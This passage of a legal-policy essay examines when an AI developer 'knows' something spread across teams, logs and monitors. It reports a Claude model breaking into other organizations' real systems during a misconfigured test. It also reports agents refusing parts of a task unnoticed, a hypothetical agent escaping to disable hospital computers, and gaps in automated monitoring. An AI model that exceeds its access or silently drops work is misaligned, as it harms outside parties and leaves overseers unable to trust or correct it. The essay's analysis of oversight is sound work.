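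The published facts fit the explanation that nobody checked, which is simpler than supposing that one engineer knew what the code did and another knew what the reward process was supposed to see. No source describes such a split, and Redwood blames inadequate processes. The case resembles the version of the coatings firm in which no one had ever heated the additive. But after the first error, the company at least knew that mistakes of this kind could happen, which makes the later ones harder to excuse.

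The same caution applies to a gap in Anthropic's protection against biological weapons. The company uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping people make such weapons. For eleven months it failed to notice that some use of its models bypassed these filters, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of unfiltered conversations at 133 million. Anthropic found no sign of misuse but conceded that there might be similar gaps elsewhere. Whoever set up the contractors' access may have known that it bypassed the filters but not that policy required them, or everyone may have assumed that the filters were on. The difference would matter to a court, but the public accounts do not show which happened.

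An outside partner built simulated networks to test Claude's hacking skills and told Claude that it had no internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, Claude did have access, and in some runs it broke into real systems belonging to other organizations. According to thezvi, Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through old tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. On 30 July, the company reported three break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts to send to METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, staff found a set that the search had missed. It showed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic then widened the search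 to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

From January to August, Anthropic's computers held a full account of the fourth break-in, but as far as anyone has reported, no employee knew of it. A single transcript described the whole event, so nobody had to combine it with other information. The firm's problem was that nobody had read the transcript, which is different from the problem that A, B and C had.

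Someone might still have seen the danger in advance. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the U.S. Congress, complained that the company had not fully answered several questions, including whether anyone inside or outside it had warned that such an incident could happen. The answer would do more to settle what Anthropic knew than any theory of group knowledge. If an engineer had warned that the partner's networks were poorly isolated, then at least one person knew of the hazard. If nobody had given a warning, the company's fault lies in how it supervised its partner and checked its logs.

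### When reviewers see the evidence and still disagree

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that access to internal information can change reviewers' conclusions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. They thought Anthropic's models probably posed little risk of catastrophic harm, mainly because the models were not capable enough. But examples that appeared only in the internal version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

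METR had much wider access in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research to a dangerous degree. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold the company had set as an early warning.

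METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both the reviewers and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure what to make of it. The reviewers' disagreement with the company was therefore not about who held which facts. In the coatings example, anyone who hears all three facts can see the danger at once, but when the evidence is ambiguous, people can share all of it and still reach no conclusion that the firm could be said to know.

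A company can't solve this by collecting opinions either. Anthropic surveyed its staff for its February report, but METR (2026) judged that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. Each employee sees a small part of the company's work, so averaging their answers has the same weakness as averaging the four teams' estimates of 4.8%.

The reviews also show that the public knows less than the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its October assessment, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders may therefore suspect that nobody at a developer has put the facts together, when in fact someone has and the company has kept the result confidential. In that case the knowledge would not be dispersed, and the collective knowledge doctrine would add nothing.

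### Flags and logs that nobody has read

Anthropic now relies heavily on AI to monitor its AI agents. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended this automated monitoring to most of its internal use of agents. ai.rud.is reports that the monitoring passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. Other information does not reach these reviewers. In one case that Webull describes, Claude agents refused to do parts of a task, and the people running them did not notice until someone checked by hand three days later. Until then, the information that the work was incomplete existed only in the agents and their logs.

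The law's usual method of attributing knowledge to a company does not apply to a fact held only in a computer program. The law attributes an agent's knowledge to the company, but Petrin (2026) explains in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that only people and legal entities can be agents, and that the law treats a program as an instrument. He warns that AI may therefore cause harm without any person or company having the state of mind that an offense requires. He expects this to be rare, since harm can usually be traced to a failing by the company, such as poor design, testing or supervision. It is still a gap in the law for offenses that require knowledge.

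In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis offered a way to close this gap. He borrowed from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the brain. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers say that he believed the museum was there even before he looked, just as people who remember the address do. According to Perrier, if companies are like Otto, their servers, databases and algorithms are parts of their minds and not merely tools, so a company knows what is in them.

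The comparison with Otto's notebook supports this conclusion only for some systems. The notebook counts as part of Otto's memory because he carries it, routinely consults it and trusts what is written in it. A monitor plays a similar role in a company if staff read its warnings every morning and act on them. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts did not play that role before August, because nobody consulted most of them. Hiller and Randall's requirement of a working structure divides systems in much the same way, although they would count a correct warning from a working monitor as company knowledge even on a day when nobody read it.

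A flag also falls short of knowledge because it may be wrong or mean very little. Anthropic's first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, and the review that followed found four incidents. If every flag counted as knowledge, the company would have known of millions of break-ins that never happened. The second stage is a better candidate, because Claude read the transcripts and reached a conclusion about each one, and the company had set up the stage for this purpose and was waiting for the result.

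### Scoring what a company could find out

Perrier would replace these comparisons with his score, which multiplies a speed term, 1/(1 + T/τ), by the reliability of the search. When an AI system does the search, reliability depends on whether it finds the right document, reports the contents accurately and catches any mistakes when it checks.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether any model reached the internet during a test. An AI tool can search the transcripts in 5 minutes, the reference time τ is 60 minutes, and the three error rates are 5%, 10% and 5%:

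- The speed term is 1/(1 + 5/60), or about 0.92.
- The reliability is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.81, if the errors are independent.
- The score is 0.92 × 0.81, or about 0.75.

An employee who needs 160 hours to read the transcripts has a speed term of 1/161, so the score is below 0.01 even if the employee never makes a mistake. Perrier uses a threshold of 0.7 in his simulations. By that standard, only the company with the AI tool could know the answer.

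In his view, a company has actual knowledge only if it has run an adequate search. If it merely could have run one, it has constructive knowledge, meaning the law treats it as knowing what it ought to have found out. By this test, Anthropic had at most constructive knowledge of the January break-in until August.

One of his simulations shows why AI might change what a company ought to find. He wrote 62 documents for an imaginary company, some of them incriminating but full of euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price fixing. A keyword search scored 0 on two of four questions because it missed the relevant documents. A search by meaning, with a language model checking the results, answered all four and scored 0.83 on each. A company that could afford the better search would find it harder to argue that the evidence was buried. This is a toy example with invented search times, but the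 point about euphemisms is a good one because people hiding something rarely use the words an auditor would search for.

The score still measures the ability to find a fact, which is different from knowing it, as in the case of the missing boy in Chicago. The distinction between actual and constructive knowledge reflects this difference. The score alone can show that a company had a poor excuse for not knowing something, but not that it knew.

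Even when a search has run, the formula's score doesn't depend on what the search found. Perrier imagines a maker of medical devices whose monitoring system tests whether fewer than 0.05% of its devices fail, and finds that 0.1% do. He says that the low score means the claim of safety is false. But a fast, accurate test gets a high score whether it finds the device safe or dangerous, so a court would have to look at the report itself, and then ask whether it matters that nobody had read it. Perrier thinks it doesn't, and says that the company then has actual knowledge of a possible defect and would be reckless not to act on it. Hiller and Randall take the same view of the coatings firm's unread warning, and both views face the objection that recklessness requires somebody to be aware of a risk.

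The choice of reference time, τ, can also decide the verdict. If τ is one minute, the AI tool's score falls from 0.75 to 0.14. If τ is 1,000 hours, the employee with the transcripts could score up to 0.86. An hour is reasonable for a routine question, but if models might be breaking into other organizations' computers, four weeks of one person's work is reasonable too. Perrier leaves others to set the reference time and the threshold, which are most of what a court would be arguing about.

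The greatest difficulty, as at the coatings firm, is that somebody has to think of the question first. Before July 2026, Anthropic had the transcripts and could search them, but had no reason to do so.

AI may weaken this last objection, because a person can ask a language model a much vaguer question. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft had omitted, misrepresented or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. No employee of a large company could search every department's records for the answer to such an open question in a month. With a reference time of an hour, the speed term for this review is about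 0.71. No one has published a figure for the review's reliability, and an AI search had already overlooked the transcripts that contained the January break-in.

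## What an AI developer should answer for when each team held part of the picture

Public accounts of real incidents rarely establish what each team knew. For example, it is still unclear how specific a warning OpenAI's testers passed on before the sycophantic update. An invented case is useful because all its facts are certain.

Suppose a frontier developer's chatbot has a safeguard for people in crisis. When a user mentions suicide, the chatbot should drop whatever it was doing and direct them to a helpline. Three teams each learn something relevant:

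- Evaluators find that the safeguard fails in 2% of ordinary conversations but in 30% of very long ones. Only one conversation in 200 is that long, so they record a minor fault to fix in the next model.
- The product team is about to launch long-term memory, which feeds a user's past conversations into each new one. The chatbot will then treat 40% of conversations as very long.
- Support staff notice that messages from distressed users have tripled since the spring.

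Nobody puts these facts together, and the company launches the feature. Over the next two months, the chatbot goes along with several users' plans to hurt themselves. One user dies and four are hospitalized.

The danger is easy to calculate for anyone who has all three facts. Before the launch, the safeguard's overall failure rate was about 2.1% (0.995 × 2% + 0.005 × 30%). With memory it is 13.2% (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30%). Suppose also that 1,000 conversations a week used to involve a user in crisis, and that this number has tripled along with the messages to support. The teams would then have expected the following after the launch:

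| Who compares notes | Expected failures per week |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the evaluators' own estimate) | 21 |
| Product and support | 60 |
| Evaluators and support | 64 |
| Evaluators and product | 132 |
| All three | 396 |

This differs from the coatings case in two ways. The three facts do not entail that anyone will get hurt, since the chatbot could fail 396 times a week without a death. And the evaluators already knew that the safeguard sometimes failed, whereas A, B and C suspected nothing. But nobody knew that a tolerable fault was about to become a serious one.

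### Eight rules applied to one launch

| Rule | Result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| One knowing employee | Knew of a small fault, not of the danger | Nobody had more than one of the three facts |
| Summed knowledge | Knew of the danger | Each team learned its fact on the job |
| *Science Applications* | Not liable for a false assurance, unless it was reckless | Whether managers realized that nobody compared test results with launch plans |
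| German duty to organize knowledge | Probably treated as knowing | A careful business would show test results to the team changing the product |
| British corporate manslaughter | Guilty if the failure was gross | How far senior managers' launch process fell below a reasonable standard |
| Diamantis | Depends | How cheap the comparison was, and how many similar developers make it |
| Sarch | Did not know | Nobody kept the teams apart to escape the law |
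| Lackey | Did not know | Nobody with authority over safety believed that the launch was dangerous |

*Science Applications* would matter only if the developer had also made a false claim for payment, for instance by certifying to a government clinic that the safeguard worked. A court that combined the teams' knowledge would also have to draw a conclusion the developer had not drawn. Diamantis complains that courts do this without admitting it, and here the conclusion would be an entire risk estimate.

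His test has a problem in this industry because there are so few frontier developers. If four out of six compare test results with launch plans, the share is 67%, and one more company raises it to 83%. One company's practices could therefore determine whether another counts as knowing, and outsiders may find it hard to learn about those practices.

The German and British rules come closest to what went wrong, which is that the developer changed how its chatbot worked without asking the people who had tested it. That is a serious fault, but a verdict that the developer knowingly endangered its users would be false. No employee did so knowingly, and no company procedure had led to the conclusion that users were in danger.

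### An order not to share, and a skipped review

Suppose the head of product had told the evaluators not to share their results with other teams. The effect of this order depends on his reason for it. If he wanted to prevent leaks about unreleased features, most of the outcomes in the table stay the same. If he feared that lawyers would use the test results against the company, then under Sarch's rule the developer would count as knowing, provided that the head of product was a senior manager. Under *Science Applications*, a jury could treat the order as evidence of deliberate ignorance.

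He might also have heard that safeguards tend to fail in long conversations, and not wanted proof before the launch. If he thought it highly probable that this safeguard would fail, that would be ordinary willful blindness. Even a court that requires one guilty person could then find that the developer knew.

In another version, no one gives such an order. The developer normally holds a review before each launch, where evaluators, product managers and support staff compare their findings. A vice president cancels the review of the memory feature because a competitor is about to launch something similar.

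Cancelling the review changes nobody's knowledge, so the developer still did not know of the danger on Lackey's account or under the one-employee rule. Sarch's rule would not apply either, because hurrying to beat a competitor is not an attempt to escape the law. The other rules become harsher on the developer. Under Diamantis's test, the effort required falls to holding one meeting. A British jury could treat the developer's own procedure as evidence of what the developer thought proper care required. If the vice president understood what the review was for, a jury could also find that cancelling it was reckless.

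A developer that skipped its review looks worse than one that never had a review, because the vice president had a specific reason to think that something might get through. This may seem odd, but the answer is to hold the second developer liable too, for never having set up a review. Both the German and the British rule allow this.

### When the reporting clock starts

New laws require frontier developers to report serious incidents within a fixed time, so regulators need to know when a company learned of one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's equivalent is the RAISE Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text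 is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary, that developers can show compliance in other ways, and that the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

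| Law or code | What starts the clock | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "discovering the critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| RAISE Act, as amended | A determination that an incident has occurred, or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule |
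| EU code | Developers that signed the code "become aware of the involvement of their model" | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health |

The two American laws probably would not apply to the chatbot deaths and injuries. Their definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It also covers stolen model weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. A family could argue that a chatbot ignoring its safeguard is a loss of control, but that stretches the phrase. The EU code is broader because it expressly includes serious harm to mental health. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*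 notes a similar difference in which risks developers must assess, since the EU code includes harmful manipulation and SB 53 does not.

Suppose a dead user's sister writes to the support desk and attaches his last conversation. The EU code gives the developer ten days to report the death once it is aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the death is enough. The ten days start when the support agent reads the letter if his awareness counts as the developer's, but if only the incident team's awareness counts, they start when he forwards it, which could be weeks later.

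To compare the American laws, imagine that one of the developer's AI agents escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. On Monday 1 March 2027, a security engineer notices unexplained traffic to an unfamiliar address. On Tuesday the hospital tells the support desk that an unknown AI agent has disabled its systems. On Friday an investigator realizes the address belongs to the hospital. A committee formally declares an incident a week later, on 12 March.

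If New York's clock ran only from a formal determination, the report would be due on 15 March, and a company could delay it by postponing the committee's meeting. The governor's memo on signing the original Act described only that trigger, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text adds the words about reasonable belief, so if one person must have the facts, the report is due on 8 March. But if a court adds the engineer's knowledge to the support desk's, the developer had sufficient facts on Tuesday, and the 72 hours ran out on Friday 5 March, the day someone first understood what had happened.

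California's fifteen-day deadline is more lenient. "Discovering" an incident most naturally means that someone has recognized it, so the report would be due on 20 March.

Neither American statute specifies whose discovery or learning counts, and the EU code's reporting rule does not specify whose awareness counts. The New York wording gives the best argument for adding employees' knowledge together, because it requires facts that would support a belief but does not require anyone to hold it. Still, a company cannot report what nobody has recognized. A sensible reading would start the clock when the facts reach someone whose job includes receiving or investigating reports of harm, or when they would have reached that person in a properly run company. Lord Hoffmann reasoned similarly in *Meridian*, holding that a company could not avoid its duty of prompt disclosure by keeping its board uninformed.

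On that reading, the support agent counts because his job is to read letters about harm. In the hospital case, the engineer and the agent would together start the clock only if a competent incident system would have connected their reports by Tuesday.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports the European Commission's view that warning signs are often scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company becomes aware of an incident, so companies should track them beforehand. The EU code requires its signatories to look for incidents in places such as police reports, news stories and social media. When they report one, they must include patterns that could reasonably be connected with it, such as data on near misses.

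The code also has a rule that might have prevented the harm. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case for accepting the risks, it must redo its risk assessment before it puts the changed model on the market. New tools and new uses can count as such changes, so long-term memory might too. But the rule covers only large-scale "systemic" risks, and it is unclear whether the risk from a weak safeguard for people in crisis would qualify.

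### False statements and staff warnings

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misstate how far they follow their own published safety framework. The RAISE Act contains the same prohibitions. Both laws exempt a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

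Suppose the evaluators had found that the safeguard against helping with biological weapons also weakened in long conversations, but the developer's safety report said it held up however long a conversation lasted, and the employee who wrote the report believed this. In a securities fraud case, many American courts would not hold the developer liable unless someone else involved in the statement had a guilty mind. The exception in SB 53 requires the statement to have been reasonable as well as honest, and publishing a claim about test results without asking the people who ran the tests is hard to defend as reasonable.

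Neither statute specifies whose good faith counts. If the evaluator had read the draft, noticed the error and kept quiet, a court would have to choose between the writer's state of mind and the evaluator's. In the ordinary case of scattered facts, though, a court can rely mostly on the requirement of reasonableness and doesn't have to add up what employees knew.

SB 53 also gives some employees a way to warn a company's leaders. A developer may not prevent staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents from telling the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. A large developer must also let these employees report such dangers anonymously inside the company. It must send whoever reported a danger monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports and its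 responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors accused of wrongdoing in a report do not receive it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists these whistleblower protections as a difference between the two laws.

This procedure would have helped the chemist at the coatings firm whose warning never reached the board. Once directors have read a warning, even a court that looks only at the minds of senior people can find that the company knew of the danger. But an employee must believe there is a danger before reporting one. In the chatbot case, the evaluators thought the fault was minor and the support staff probably would not qualify for the special protections, so nobody would have filed a report.

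A developer that skips its own review may break SB 53 even if no one knew of a danger. Large developers must publish how they review risk assessments when deciding to release a model, and California can fine them up to $1 million for not following their published framework. In New York the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties, and they concern catastrophic risks, so the families in the chatbot case would have to rely on ordinary civil law.

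### What a reasonable developer would have found out

The families would probably sue for negligence, which Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes as the only form of American injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Jurors would ask what a reasonably careful developer would have done before launching a memory feature. If they thought such a developer would have tested the safeguard with the feature switched on, proof that the teams never spoke would not excuse the developer and would help the families' case.

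Knowledge still matters in such a case, but it is enough that the company should have known. Ramakrishnan cites a Pennsylvania decision holding that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that the drug is too harmful for anyone to use.

He would make the families' task even easier. If a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, he argues, its behavior is strong evidence that the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the chatbot anyway. Both would be negligent, so a jury should be able to find for the families without proof of which happened. A stronger version of this rule would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Either version suits cases of scattered knowledge, since only the defendant's employees could explain who knew what.

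The families would still have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. Even if the teams had met, they might have decided to launch anyway and fix the safeguard later. Users who suffered severe distress without physical injury might get nothing, because negligence law protects people from purely emotional harm only in limited circumstances. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend that protection.

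Punitive damages require more, typically that the defendant consciously disregarded a known and substantial risk. This may be one reason real complaints are not mainly about scattered facts. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health. If the family is right, people at the company raised concerns and others overruled them, which is much worse than the invented case.

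Punitive damages would be hard to justify on the original facts of that case, because the evaluators accepted a small risk and nobody was aware of the large one. The vice president's decision to cancel the review is a stronger basis for them, if she realized that the review might have uncovered something serious. To prove fraud, the families would need to show that someone knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

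### Warning about AI in general

AI companies often warn publicly that their technology could cause harm. Suppose the developer's website had said for years that chatbots can behave unpredictably and may be bad for vulnerable people. The families' lawyers would quote this to show that the company knew.

It would help them show that the injury was foreseeable, which courts usually require before holding a company liable. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a company's acknowledgment that serious misuse is possible supports a finding that the misuse was foreseeable. Similarly, the developer could hardly claim that nobody could have imagined its chatbot harming a person in crisis.

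But foreseeing a kind of harm is different from knowing about a particular fault. A car maker can know that brakes sometimes fail, and warn about it in every manual, without knowing that this year's model has a cracked brake line. Nothing on the developer's website suggests the developer knew that long-term memory would disable a safeguard. If a court treated general warnings as knowledge of every specific fault, companies that said nothing about the dangers of AI would be safer from punitive damages than those that spoke openly. The developer's general warning is also a poor defense, because it did not tell users that the safeguard was about to get worse.

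### Whether adding up knowledge discourages testing

Adding together what different employees know can leave the developer worse off for having tested long conversations, just as it could leave the coatings firm worse off for having surveyed its customers. Ramakrishnan thinks liability of any kind already discourages companies from investigating risks, because test results can help plaintiffs prove what caused an injury and can expose the company to punitive damages. This especially worries him in the case of AI, because society depends on developers to discover many of its dangers.

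An example with invented numbers shows when the effect is serious. Suppose an untested safeguard has a 10% chance of leading to harm that would cost the developer $20 million, an expected cost of $2 million. A test would find the fault, and the developer would fix it unless the result got lost between teams, which happens half the time. If the result gets lost and people come to harm, a court adds up what the teams knew and awards another $30 million in punitive damages. With testing, the expected cost is 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million. The developer therefore expects to save $500,000 by not testing, even though the test would halve the chance of harm.

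If only one result in five got lost, however, the expected cost with testing would fall to $1 million, and the test would be worth doing. The break-even point is a loss rate of 40%. Summed knowledge therefore mainly discourages testing at companies that are bad at passing results on. It also gives those companies a reason to improve, but they may find it cheaper to stop testing.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, is more optimistic about written records. In *The 6D effect*, he argues that documenting a danger effectively creates a duty to investigate it, because lawyers can obtain the document after an accident and use it to show the company knew. One email can therefore make a company much more careful. His examples include the Ford Pinto, where Ford's leaders ignored warnings about the car's fuel system. He advises employees to put dangers in writing, and he advises companies that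 care about safety to document all discussions of risk.

Casper acknowledges that the same incentive leads companies to tell staff not to write such things down. His argument is strongest once a warning exists, but the fear of lawsuits causes harm earlier, when managers decide which tests to run and what people may put in an email. Protections like those in SB 53 make it harder to silence employees but don't require anyone to run a test.

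Casper's examples also do not depend on adding employees' knowledge together. At Ford, particular people received the warnings. An evaluator who wrote "this safeguard fails in long conversations, so check it before launching anything that makes them longer" would have given the product team both parts of the problem. If the team read this and ignored it, a court could apply the ordinary rule about one knowing employee. Casper's duty to investigate therefore does not require summed knowledge or the extra penalty for results lost by accident.

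A better way to encourage testing is to make ignorance expensive too. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose harm they had caused, or that did not hire independent experts to look for such risks. If a developer that had not tested its safeguard faced an extra $30 million in damages, its expected cost in the example would rise from $2 million to $5 million. Testing would then be cheaper even if half the results got lost. But he doubts that liability alone can solve the problem, and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

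### Good reasons to keep teams apart

Developers also have legitimate reasons to restrict what employees can see. A test that shows how to get past a safeguard gives instructions for misusing the model. Support messages contain private details about people in crisis. An employee with broad access could steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer could be negligent if it fails to guard against such theft. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. Even the state office that receives their reports on internal risks must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know".

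A court that simply added up what everyone knew would ignore these reasons, and might push developers to share dangerous information too widely. Under Sarch's rule, a court would avoid this by asking why managers set up the barrier, but their motives are hard to prove.

It is more useful to look at what the barrier blocked. The evaluators could have kept their prompts secret and told the product team only that the safeguard weakened as conversations grew longer. Support staff could have reported that messages from distressed users had tripled without sharing the messages. Sometimes the conclusion itself is sensitive, as when it would tell an attacker how to defeat a safeguard against biological weapons. Security then requires that few people know it, but still allows some of them to compare it with what other teams have found.

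The EU code offers one way to arrange this. Signatories must assign clear responsibilities, and they can do so by putting an executive who does not run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk, though other arrangements also qualify. The people with such responsibilities must have the staff, money and computing power they need, as well as "access to information and knowledge". They would therefore need access to information across the barriers between teams. In the chatbot case, a sentence from each team would have been enough for such an executive to recognize the hazard, and a developer that gave nobody that access could not blame security for missing it.
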